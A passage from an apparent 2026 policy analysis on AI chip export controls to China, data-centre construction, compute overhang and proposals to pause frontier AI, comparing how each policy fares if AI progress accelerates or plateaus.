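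Rental is the largest route around the controls, and for years it was mostly legal, because the controls covered selling chips but not using them over the internet. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can train large models on rented chips so far from China. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres.

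Smuggling is hard to measure, although ChinaTalk is even less sure of its figure for rental. Epoch AI adds up the published allegations, most of them untested in court, and gets almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. Ordinary servers account for some of the gap, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware.

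Controls on these routes take very different amounts of time to affect AI systems. Cutting off rental is quickest because the chips are already installed and running. Stopping sales takes longer. A company needs perhaps six to twelve months to buy and install chips, then another six to eighteen to develop a model on them, so a sales ban affects new models after one to two and a half years. Its effect on how many users a company can serve appears sooner.

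Controls on components can take even longer to have an effect if buyers expect them and stock up first. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory layers to feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese firms built up more than 10 million stacks of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

Restricting chipmaking equipment is the slowest way to limit Chinese AI, because it has to reduce the output of factories before it reduces the supply of chips and, later, affects models. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the best chips. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines that must print each layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. A new equipment restriction imposed now would probably do little to Chinese AI before about 2030.

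### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced in mid-November that it was extending the controls to data centres in third countries, effective 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the receiving data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

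"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 100,000 or more in the clusters that train leading models. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among sites, because linked data centres count as one. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

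The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, but formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licensing, including a control on exporting model weights.

Its effects were visible within weeks. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told South-East Asian customers that they could not ship servers already on order. One gap is that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes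 a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring some foreign use of American-hosted compute under export law.

### A decisive lead or a push to self-reliance

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, traces the dispute over chip controls to a disagreement about fully automated recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and many China hawks think such self-improvement may be months away and could give whoever gets there first a decisive lead. They conclude that the United States should use its advantage in compute while it lasts. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his allies see it as another step in normal AI development. They argue that tighter controls would speed China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

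This is the closest the literature comes to saying that chip controls help or harm depending on the pace of AI progress. Rhodium Group identifies the trajectory of progress as the fundamental question, but it attributes each half of the reversal to a different camp and does not itself claim that controls do net harm if progress is gradual. Both camps also have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

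Rhodium Group tests two policies. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on rental and smuggling, and withdraw the licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The table shows the ratio of the American stock of compute to all the compute available to Chinese firms.

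| Policy | 2027 | 2030, Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict enforcement produces the larger gap in every column, so these figures alone do not show a reversal. What a reversal would require is easier to see if the United States is given 100 units of compute in 2030 under either policy. Under a transactional policy, China has 20 units if its own chip output grows slowly and 33 if it grows quickly. Under strict enforcement, it has about 6 or 20. Enforcement therefore reduces China's compute by about 14 units in either case, and fast growth in its own chip output adds about 14.

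Huang argues that enforcement *causes* faster growth. Even if enforcement accounted for the entire difference between slow and fast growth, the faster growth would only offset enforcement's direct effect, and the gap would be 5x under either policy. If enforcement raised the chance of fast growth by 20 percentage points, China would gain about 3 units on average from the extra effort and lose 14 from the controls. On this measure, controls could backfire by 2030 only if they pushed China's growth well beyond Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

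The self-reliance argument is stronger when it concerns the kind of compute China has. In the transactional case with slow growth, China has 20 units, but about 14 depend on American permission, which Washington could later withdraw. With strict enforcement and fast growth, China also has 20 units, but nearly all are its own. In the first case, the United States can threaten to cut off compute in a future dispute. If AI improves gradually, it may have many chances to use that threat. In a rapid takeoff, the threat is less useful because Chinese developers could train their models before Washington decided to act, then move the weights to China.

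The figures also stop in 2030, and China needs longer than that to benefit from self-reliance. Someone who expects decades of ordinary progress could therefore accept every number in the table and still oppose controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the longer-run worry that China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, a scale the United States can match only together with its allies.

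If capabilities plateaued, export controls would bring less benefit even if they still worked, because more chips would let American companies run more copies of models without making the models much better. China could also run models on weaker chips, since running a model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Assuming Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, Epoch AI finds that it may offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, though the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a telecoms analyst interviewed for the state-run Global Times expects China to trail at the frontier for some time, but to do as well as the United States or better at making practical AI cheap.

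### Why Chinese chip production decides the result in 2030

Once enforcement removes most foreign chips, nearly all of China's compute has to come from its own factories, and nobody knows how fast their output will grow. That output is small in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips this year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's total output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million.

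Even that figure overstates what Chinese industry can make on its own, because many of these chips contain foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 of them use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while another 750,000 use a slower kind that China can make more easily. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would produce about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

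That factor of 200 comes from Nvidia having 73 times as much usable memory and getting 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028, as the Chinese manufacturer CXMT gives far more of its capacity to high-bandwidth memory. But it expects the advantage per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve, which leaves Nvidia's overall advantage at about 100 times. China can make up a shortage of memory by building factories, but it will find it harder to improve each chip without extreme ultraviolet machines, which Epoch AI does not expect it to make until after 2030.

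The forecasts vary more widely after 2028. On optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about 1 million in 2028. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But a rise of at least twelvefold in two years would greatly increase the supply within China, which is why Rhodium Group's estimate of the 2030 gap under strict enforcement ranges from 5x to 17x. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind throughout.

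Epoch AI describes one way the controls could speed up this growth. When Chinese developers can't get Nvidia chips, they move work onto Huawei's, run into faults in Huawei's software and report them. The software improves, which attracts more developers. So far the effect is weak. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls have already promoted self-reliance and pushed Chinese businesses to make AI progress depend less on the number of chips.

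Much of this might have happened anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. AI Central reports that after Washington cleared the H200 for sale to China, Chinese customs agents received instructions to block it, and that the US commerce secretary said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales there. If Beijing turns down American chips when it can have them, allowing more sales will do little to keep China dependent on them. But Chinese companies do not always share their government's preference. Some had planned to run models on H200s before shipments of that chip family halted.

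The evidence that China has made many chips without outside help is also weaker than it looks. An Nvidia report highlighted Huawei's supply of 2 to 3 million AI chips. The Wire China quotes Lennart Heim, an independent chip policy researcher, asking in response why Huawei would have gone to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, if it could produce that many itself. Heim puts American output from January 2025 to the end of 2026 at more than 60 million equally powerful chips.

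### How much of a lead controls can buy

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI systems to have arrived. In the first, the United States has closed loopholes involving smuggling, overseas data centres and equipment. It has also stopped "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a rival model's outputs and trains its own model on them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese military uses them to break into infrastructure around the world, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to poorer countries.

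Both versions assume that AI advances quickly. Anthropic does not ask how valuable controls would be if progress stalled, so the paper covers only the case that favours them. Its reasoning does show why faster progress would make controls more valuable. Developers need compute to test new algorithms as well as to train models, and as AI does more of the research, compute also determines how many artificial researchers a country can run. A country with 12 times the compute of another and equally good models could run about 12 times as many.

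*Securing the AGI Laurel*, written by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that controls take effect in the opposite order, becoming decisive only around 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions of chips. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. He puts the United States at 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China at about 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. By pooling its chips, China could match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

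On this account, controls have the least effect if takeoff is near and the most if progress keeps requiring larger training runs. The disagreement with Anthropic is about what produces a lead. If one large training run is enough, pooling chips works and controls fail in the short term. If the lead comes from running many AI researchers and experiments at once, total compute matters, and a 12x gap is a serious handicap from the start. The second case fits recursive self-improvement better, because most of its compute goes to research. If progress plateaus, Harithas's argument favours controls less than it first appears to, because once training runs stop growing, China has a fixed target that it can eventually reach.

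Controls might also change the odds of a takeoff. CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need less compute. Anthropic replies that finding such algorithms also takes compute, so a shortage slows that work too. But if Chinese developers do find them and publish their results, as they often have, American companies could use the same methods on many times more chips. A policy meant to slow China would then have helped speed up frontier AI development. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

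### Whether chip policy comes too late to matter

Chip policy may not matter on any timeline. If a takeoff happens by 2028, factories and power stations begun today will not be ready in time, so the location of most of the chips is already settled. If AI adds a few percentage points to economic growth over many years, the gains go mainly to whoever uses it best. Chips, like oil, tend to go where buyers will pay most. Unless controls stop all trade, they act like a tax, raising the price of chips in China and encouraging smuggling.

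On this view, controls have little value whether progress stalls or accelerates, so their effect doesn't reverse. There is some support for the comparison with a tax. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute, and lower Chinese spending accounts for a factor of 4. But the effects of price and spending are hard to separate, because Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought the best chips freely.

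The argument is strongest against policies on where chips are made, because a new factory in Arizona or Taiwan takes years to affect supply. But a ban on selling or renting existing chips can affect Chinese models within months to a couple of years, soon enough to matter if a takeoff comes in 2028 or 2029. There is also a middle range between short and long timelines, from about 2028 to 2035, when controls imposed now would have had time to work but China would probably still lack the machines to make replacement chips.

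Renting chips is an imperfect substitute for owning them. Developers want their own data centres for cost and reliability, a government can cut off access to rented ones, and Chinese privacy law makes it harder to process some data abroad. Someone who thought chip policy irrelevant should therefore accept that export controls probably affect who leads in AI, but could still doubt subsidies for factories and be unsure whether the lead justifies the controls' downsides. On the shortest timelines, the objection to the controls can be stronger, because a fight over hardware could do harm if what people most need is an international effort to keep AI under control.

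### Controls and cooperation on safety

Suppose a rapid takeoff is close and the safest response is for the United States and China to stop together. Each would have to trust the other to keep its word, and export controls make that harder because China regards the technology as essential to its future. Chinese leaders are also unlikely to accept a permanent limit below the American one, and the larger the American lead, the more the United States gives up by agreeing to an equal limit. Cold War arms treaties may be a precedent, since Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals only when the Soviet Union had come close to parity.

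On this view, controls do harm in a takeoff, which is when the hawks value them most. The same critics can also oppose controls under slow progress, because they think treating a major trading partner as an outcast gives it less reason not to act like one. They then oppose controls at either speed, and they differ from the hawks in rejecting the premise that AI built under American leadership would turn out well.

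The opposing argument is that the United States can slow down only if China is slower too. Rhodium Group attributes this reasoning to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in November for speed limits on frontier development. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's careful developer, who can stop for safety work only while the lead lasts. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead of 24 months would allow a much longer stop. Anthropic adds that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip precautions, and says only 3 of China's 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

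The two arguments concern different kinds of slowdown. Controls make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but may hinder a slowdown that needs China's agreement. Slowing down alone also requires the leader to give up some of its lead to be more careful. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which means that nobody has yet used it to slow down. If companies try to protect the lead instead, the safety case for controls fails even if the controls keep China behind.

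China's recent statements are mixed evidence about cooperation. In October, Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry protesting, but also hoping that the United States would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". The ministry was harsher after the rule on remote access a month later. It said the measure departed from what the two heads of state had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the threat came days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

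As of October, the restrictions had not stopped China from asking for talks. But asking for talks is easy, and a joint halt would require each side to let the other check what its data centres were doing. The controls could even help secure such an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections. Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States this sort of leverage over AI governance. To use that leverage, Washington would have to give up some of the lead that the controls protect.

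## Building data centres and chips faster

New power stations, faster permits for data centres and subsidies for chip factories affect how many AI chips there are, whereas export controls affect which countries get them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of US GDP. It warns that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are increasingly limiting construction. A government that wanted more compute could expand the grid and issue permits faster.

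Nobody in this debate states outright that the buildout is good in a plateau and bad in a takeoff. Critics who fear a takeoff say extra chips would make it faster, and rarely discuss a plateau. The companies behind the buildout expect AI to keep improving. Their interests run the other way, because they would make money if AI accelerates and lose money if it stalls.

### How a compute overhang works

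Suppose developers use 10 units of chips for their best model, and adding more no longer produces better models with their current methods. Companies keep buying chips to serve customers, and the stock grows to 80 units. Then somebody finds a method that gets ten times as much out of each chip and keeps improving with scale. The effective compute behind the best model rises from 10 to 800, because developers can apply the method to eight times as many chips as before. If the method had been found at the start, effective compute would have risen only to 100.

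Chips also matter after training, because they can run the trained model. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an essay with a simple mathematical model of takeoff, assumes that 100 times the training compute is used to train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much data. Each copy then needs 10 times as much compute to run, but the computer that trained the model is 100 times larger, so it can run 10 times as many copies. If the model can do research, a larger training computer therefore provides more AI researchers as soon as training ends.

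Chips that are busy today can still be part of an overhang, because a company can take them away from customers and use them for a better system.

### Altman's case for starting early

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang as a reason to build advanced AI soon. He argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that OpenAI has done its best safety work with its most capable models. He thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, and that short timelines made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*). If human-level AI arrives while chips are scarce, it can't grow much until factories make more.

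This is an argument for doing the research early, and it counts against speeding up chip production. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to speed it up. Obsolete points out that even 1% of that would nearly double the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, and that many people in AI safety expect more compute to make a takeoff both earlier and faster. Altman never raised the $7 trillion, but in a later comment on the article, its writer notes that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals during 2025.

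*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, calls Altman's argument an excuse that his later conduct exposed. His inconsistency doesn't make the argument wrong, though. A possible defence is that if leading developers use each new chip immediately, capability rises in small steps and no surplus builds up. That would prevent a jump caused by hardware alone, but not one caused by a better method, which improves the output of every chip already in use. The supplement gives the hypothetical example of an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers to run, but is smart enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs. These soon lead to a thousand AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster.

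In the illustrative model, early investment raises the peak pace of takeoff, though the model's author had expected it to soften takeoff. Capability in the model depends on developers' spending, the compute each dollar buys and the capability each unit of compute yields. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level. Developers who reach that level by spending more have found fewer of the possible software improvements, so the first AI researchers have more left to find. When spending rises three times as fast before takeoff, the peak pace increases from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year, where each order of magnitude is a tenfold gain in effective compute. When the model also counts the extra AI researchers that a larger computer can run, the peak pace increases from 24 to 52.

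Several of the inputs are arbitrary, so only the direction of these results means much. Even the direction depends on timelines. If takeoff is so far away that spending would have reached its ceiling anyway, spending more now doesn't affect takeoff speed. A commenter objects that the ceiling keeps rising because world spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so a developer who waits will have more chips to draw on. This objection supports Altman's original case for using existing chips sooner, but not the case for making more.

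### Evidence from other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology stood still for outside reasons while its main input kept improving, and then caught up rapidly. It checked several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 cost and production records and a set of 21 case studies, and found no good example.

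The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and did not properly resume until 1963. Once drivers put jet engines, which had since been developed for aircraft, in their cars, the record rose very fast for two years, but it never quite reached the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people were trying to break the record, which may explain why nobody used a jet engine earlier. Prohibition in the United States offers even less support. Americans drank less after it ended than before it began, so alcohol probably did not become suddenly cheap, although AI Impacts could not find cost data to check. Advocates of lighter regulation of nuclear power hope to return to the construction costs of the 1960s, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have reached by now.

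AI Impacts was interested in government bans, so it set aside technologies that stalled for technical reasons, but these are the better comparison for a plateau. Fibre-optic cables improved steadily, stalled, and then returned to the earlier trend in a burst. Engineers needed three changes at once to move from the third generation of cable to the fourth, and together these produced a large gain. Particle accelerators also had slow periods that ended when physicists found new designs. A technical stall can therefore end in rapid catch-up. For chip policy, the part of the overhang argument that matters is the claim that a stockpile makes the later burst bigger. Better designs caused the bursts in these cases, and there is no sign that stockpiled materials made them bigger.

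One of AI Impacts' explanations for the missing examples also applies to a plateau. Aircraft makers would have developed jet engines whatever racing drivers did, but AI companies are among the main buyers of AI chips. If AI disappoints, they will order fewer chips, and the stock of chips will grow more slowly.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which is mainly about legal limits on training, Zach Stein-Perlman lists what the size of an overhang depends on. It depends partly on whether a developer that stops scaling up can later jump to where it would have been, or can only resume at the old pace. He expects something in between, because developers learn from each large run how to do the next. It also depends on whether the limit disappears suddenly or gradually. Stalled progress also cuts off the revenue, data and research tools that better AI would have supplied, which makes full catch-up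 less likely. Finally, people may disagree about how much worse it is to get two years of progress at once than over two years. Stein-Perlman finds the common claim that slowing AI creates a dangerous overhang "far too strong".

### Shortage and lead times

By 2026 the immediate problem was too little compute. Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that the AI boom drew on unused potential, including graphics-chip factories that could switch to AI and office work that people already did on computers. That potential is being used up. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling, but rose sharply because customers wanted every chip available. Newman expects the shortage to slow AI progress without stopping it.

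A shortage means that nobody can quickly rent a huge idle stock of chips, but it offers less protection against a company that reassigns its own chips. Newman reports that the total stock of chips is still doubling every seven months. At that rate, a method found two years into a plateau could run on about eleven times as many chips as one found at the start.

Companies might cancel some orders before then, but not all, because large projects take years. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimates how long each way of getting more compute takes.

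| Main constraint | Investment by one developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

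Most of the compute from permits granted today will arrive in 2028 or later, too late to affect a takeoff in 2027 but not one in 2029. If a plateau has already begun, much of the new capacity will open after the plateau has become obvious.

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. It predicted that compute would soon grow more slowly as a result, with investors building in stages and waiting to see returns before committing to the next stage. Spending has not slowed yet. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

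### Extra chips in a takeoff

In a takeoff, developers would use extra chips to run experiments and AI systems that do research. The same chips could run safety research, search software for flaws and help defend hospitals or power grids. If safety work got a fixed share of compute, doubling the compute would double both safety and capabilities research, which might seem to change nothing important.

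But some safety work depends on human time, such as legislators agreeing on rules and hospitals installing fixes. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that making AI reliably care about what its designers want takes a long series of steps, each building on the last, so more hardware can't complete them all at once. Suppose extra chips shorten a takeoff from twelve months to six. AI researchers may get through the same amount of safety work, but governments and everyone else have half the time. So for anyone worried about control, building more chips is probably harmful in a takeoff.

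There are two exceptions. A government could reserve new compute for safety and defence, which is a different policy from speeding up construction for whoever wants it. The extra chips could also give a careful country or company a longer lead, but that helps only if it then slows down.

### Whether the buildout pays in a plateau

If AI progress levels off, building more chips makes AI cheaper and easier to get. Newman pays $400 a month for two subscriptions, and some engineers spend hundreds of dollars a day on coding agents. A plateau would also free up the chips that developers now use for research and large training runs, so prices could fall quickly.

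If AI progress stalled, further gains in efficiency would help users but could ruin the owners of data centres. Newman reports that the cost of a given level of AI has been falling tenfold a year as developers find more efficient methods. If that continued through a plateau, the same work would need a tenth as many chips a year later, and use would have to grow tenfold to keep the existing chips busy. Customers now spend much of the saving on stronger models that do more, but in a plateau there would be no stronger models to buy.

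Fitzgerald puts the four companies' planned investment for 2026 at $720–740 billion, and thinks a trillion is likely in 2027. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the other companies divide their spending the same way and their buildings last 20 years on average, the 2026 investment alone will cost about $90 billion a year in depreciation, before electricity, staff or interest. This estimate is rough and somewhat too high for AI alone, since about a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment went to businesses other than its cloud division. For comparison, Anthropic's annualised revenue is about $65 billion, which has to cover more than renting chips.

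So far, demand is keeping up. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses in October. Amazon expects its own cloud business to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. But over the past twelve months the four companies had $62 billion left after running costs and investment, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and to $152 billion in leases and other obligations that have yet to begin. Together these commitments equal more than five years of Google's investment at its 2026 rate.

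Outside partners now carry some of the risk. Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent under leases starting in 2028 and 2029. If AI progress stalled before then, Meta would owe rent on buildings it might not need, and its partners might find few others who wanted them.

Investors can lose money without the public losing too. When a company goes bankrupt, its chips still work, and a new owner who bought them cheaply could sell compute at low prices. The public does lose if the money could have built something more useful, or if a collapse spreads through the financial system. It also pays through higher prices. Debate Arguments, a newsletter for competitive debaters, reports that capacity prices, which are paid to power stations for being available, rose nearly tenfold in two years on PJM, a large eastern US grid, mostly because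 of data centres. Households help to cover these payments. Newman adds that the shortage of memory chips has raised the prices of laptops and phones.

The economic gain from abundant AI has limits too. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that software makes up about 2% of US spending, so even free software would boost the economy only modestly. Land, natural resources and other things that AI can't supply would still limit growth. The example somewhat understates what AI could add, since AI can also do other kinds of office work, but it gives a reason to doubt that every additional chip is worth having.

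So it is unclear whether building faster does more good than harm if AI progress stalls. Removing pointless permit delays is probably worthwhile if owners pay for their own power and bear their own losses. Subsidies look worse, because the public would pay for capacity that private investors already seem too eager to build. Building faster helps most clearly if progress is steady, because new models keep the chips in use and people have time to adapt.

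### Halting construction

Many Americans want to stop the buildout. The day after the November elections, Merino (2026) reported in *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1* that voters were approving almost every local measure to restrict or ban data centres. Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that the industry fears other states will copy New York's one-year moratorium. Bernard (2026) finds in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that only 11% of recent bills on data centres offered or increased incentives to build, down from 32% in an earlier survey.

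The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Bernie Sanders introduced in March, goes much further. It would halt construction and upgrades at any data centre that develops or runs AI at scale, and at any that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or wiring for very high-power racks. That power threshold is low compared with the roughly 300 megawatts xAI's Colossus cluster needed in 2025. The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers' jobs and incomes, and preventing new data centres from raising household bills. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) describes a November press conference at which senior House Democrats backed the bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump's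 administration favours more data centres.

A halt to data centre construction would slow a takeoff by limiting the available chips, but perhaps not by much. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* (2026), an essay by a writer who shares Sanders's fears about superintelligence, estimates that a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. Existing data centres would keep running, and developers would work on using them better. The writer also worries that China would carry on, and that voters would come to associate AI safety with weak complaints about water use.

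A reader of that essay adds that a freeze could create an overhang. This objection is weaker against a construction ban, which limits how many chips accumulate, than against a limit on training, which doesn't. Stein-Perlman says the overhang worry clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive. In the illustrative model, holding back hardware while software improves makes the eventual takeoff slower. Companies could still catch up somewhat if they stored chips and prepared power supplies while they waited, but they would then need a year or two to build data centres, so the extra compute would not arrive all at once.

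A more serious problem is that data centre construction could move abroad. Debate Arguments' *Resolved* predicts that compute would go to the Gulf, Europe and South-East Asia. This already happens on a small scale. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. A local ban can thus leave the total number of chips unchanged, and it may not even protect residents from higher bills, because everyone in a utility's service region shares the costs. Sanders's bill tries to prevent moves abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. That could hold back most foreign construction that relies on American-controlled chips, but it would have little effect on China's own factories.

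In a plateau, a moratorium would hold down electricity prices and stop companies from adding to a glut. It would also keep AI expensive and protect the owners of existing data centres from competition. The harm would depend on how long the moratorium lasted, and sources disagree about that. AI Impacts argues that temporary bans tend to become permanent, while the essay on Sanders's bill predicts that lobbying and fear of China would bring an early repeal. None of the bill's conditions for ending the moratorium refers to how fast AI is improving, so Congress could leave it in force through years of stagnation or lift it just as a takeoff began.

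A narrower remedy would address concerns about electricity bills. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the House has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the full cost of their power. Charging them this way would better protect the public from a failed buildout, while companies that expected their chips to be profitable could keep building. However, this would do very little to slow a takeoff.

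## Pausing or slowing frontier development

Unlike a ban on building data centres, which limits how many chips AI developers can use, a pause in frontier development limits what they do with the chips they have. People use the word "pause" for anything from a company spending three extra months on tests to a worldwide ban with no end date. These proposals differ in when the pause would start, what it would stop and who would take part.

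A pause could start now or when AI is about to take over its own development. It could stop large training runs, research into better algorithms, chip production, or some combination of these. It could cover one company, one country or every country able to build frontier AI. Each choice can determine whether the pause helps or harms. For example, if training stops but chip production continues, a compute overhang builds up, and if only one company stops, it may lose its lead to a rival.

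### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Suppose the launch would kill everyone with probability *x*. Launching then gives people more years on average if

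(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure is so high almost entirely because it assumes a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting has a price, because about one person in 40 dies each year before a launch can help them. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

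*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the result is negative, launching at once is best. The table applies the formula to two values of *p*.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
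|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

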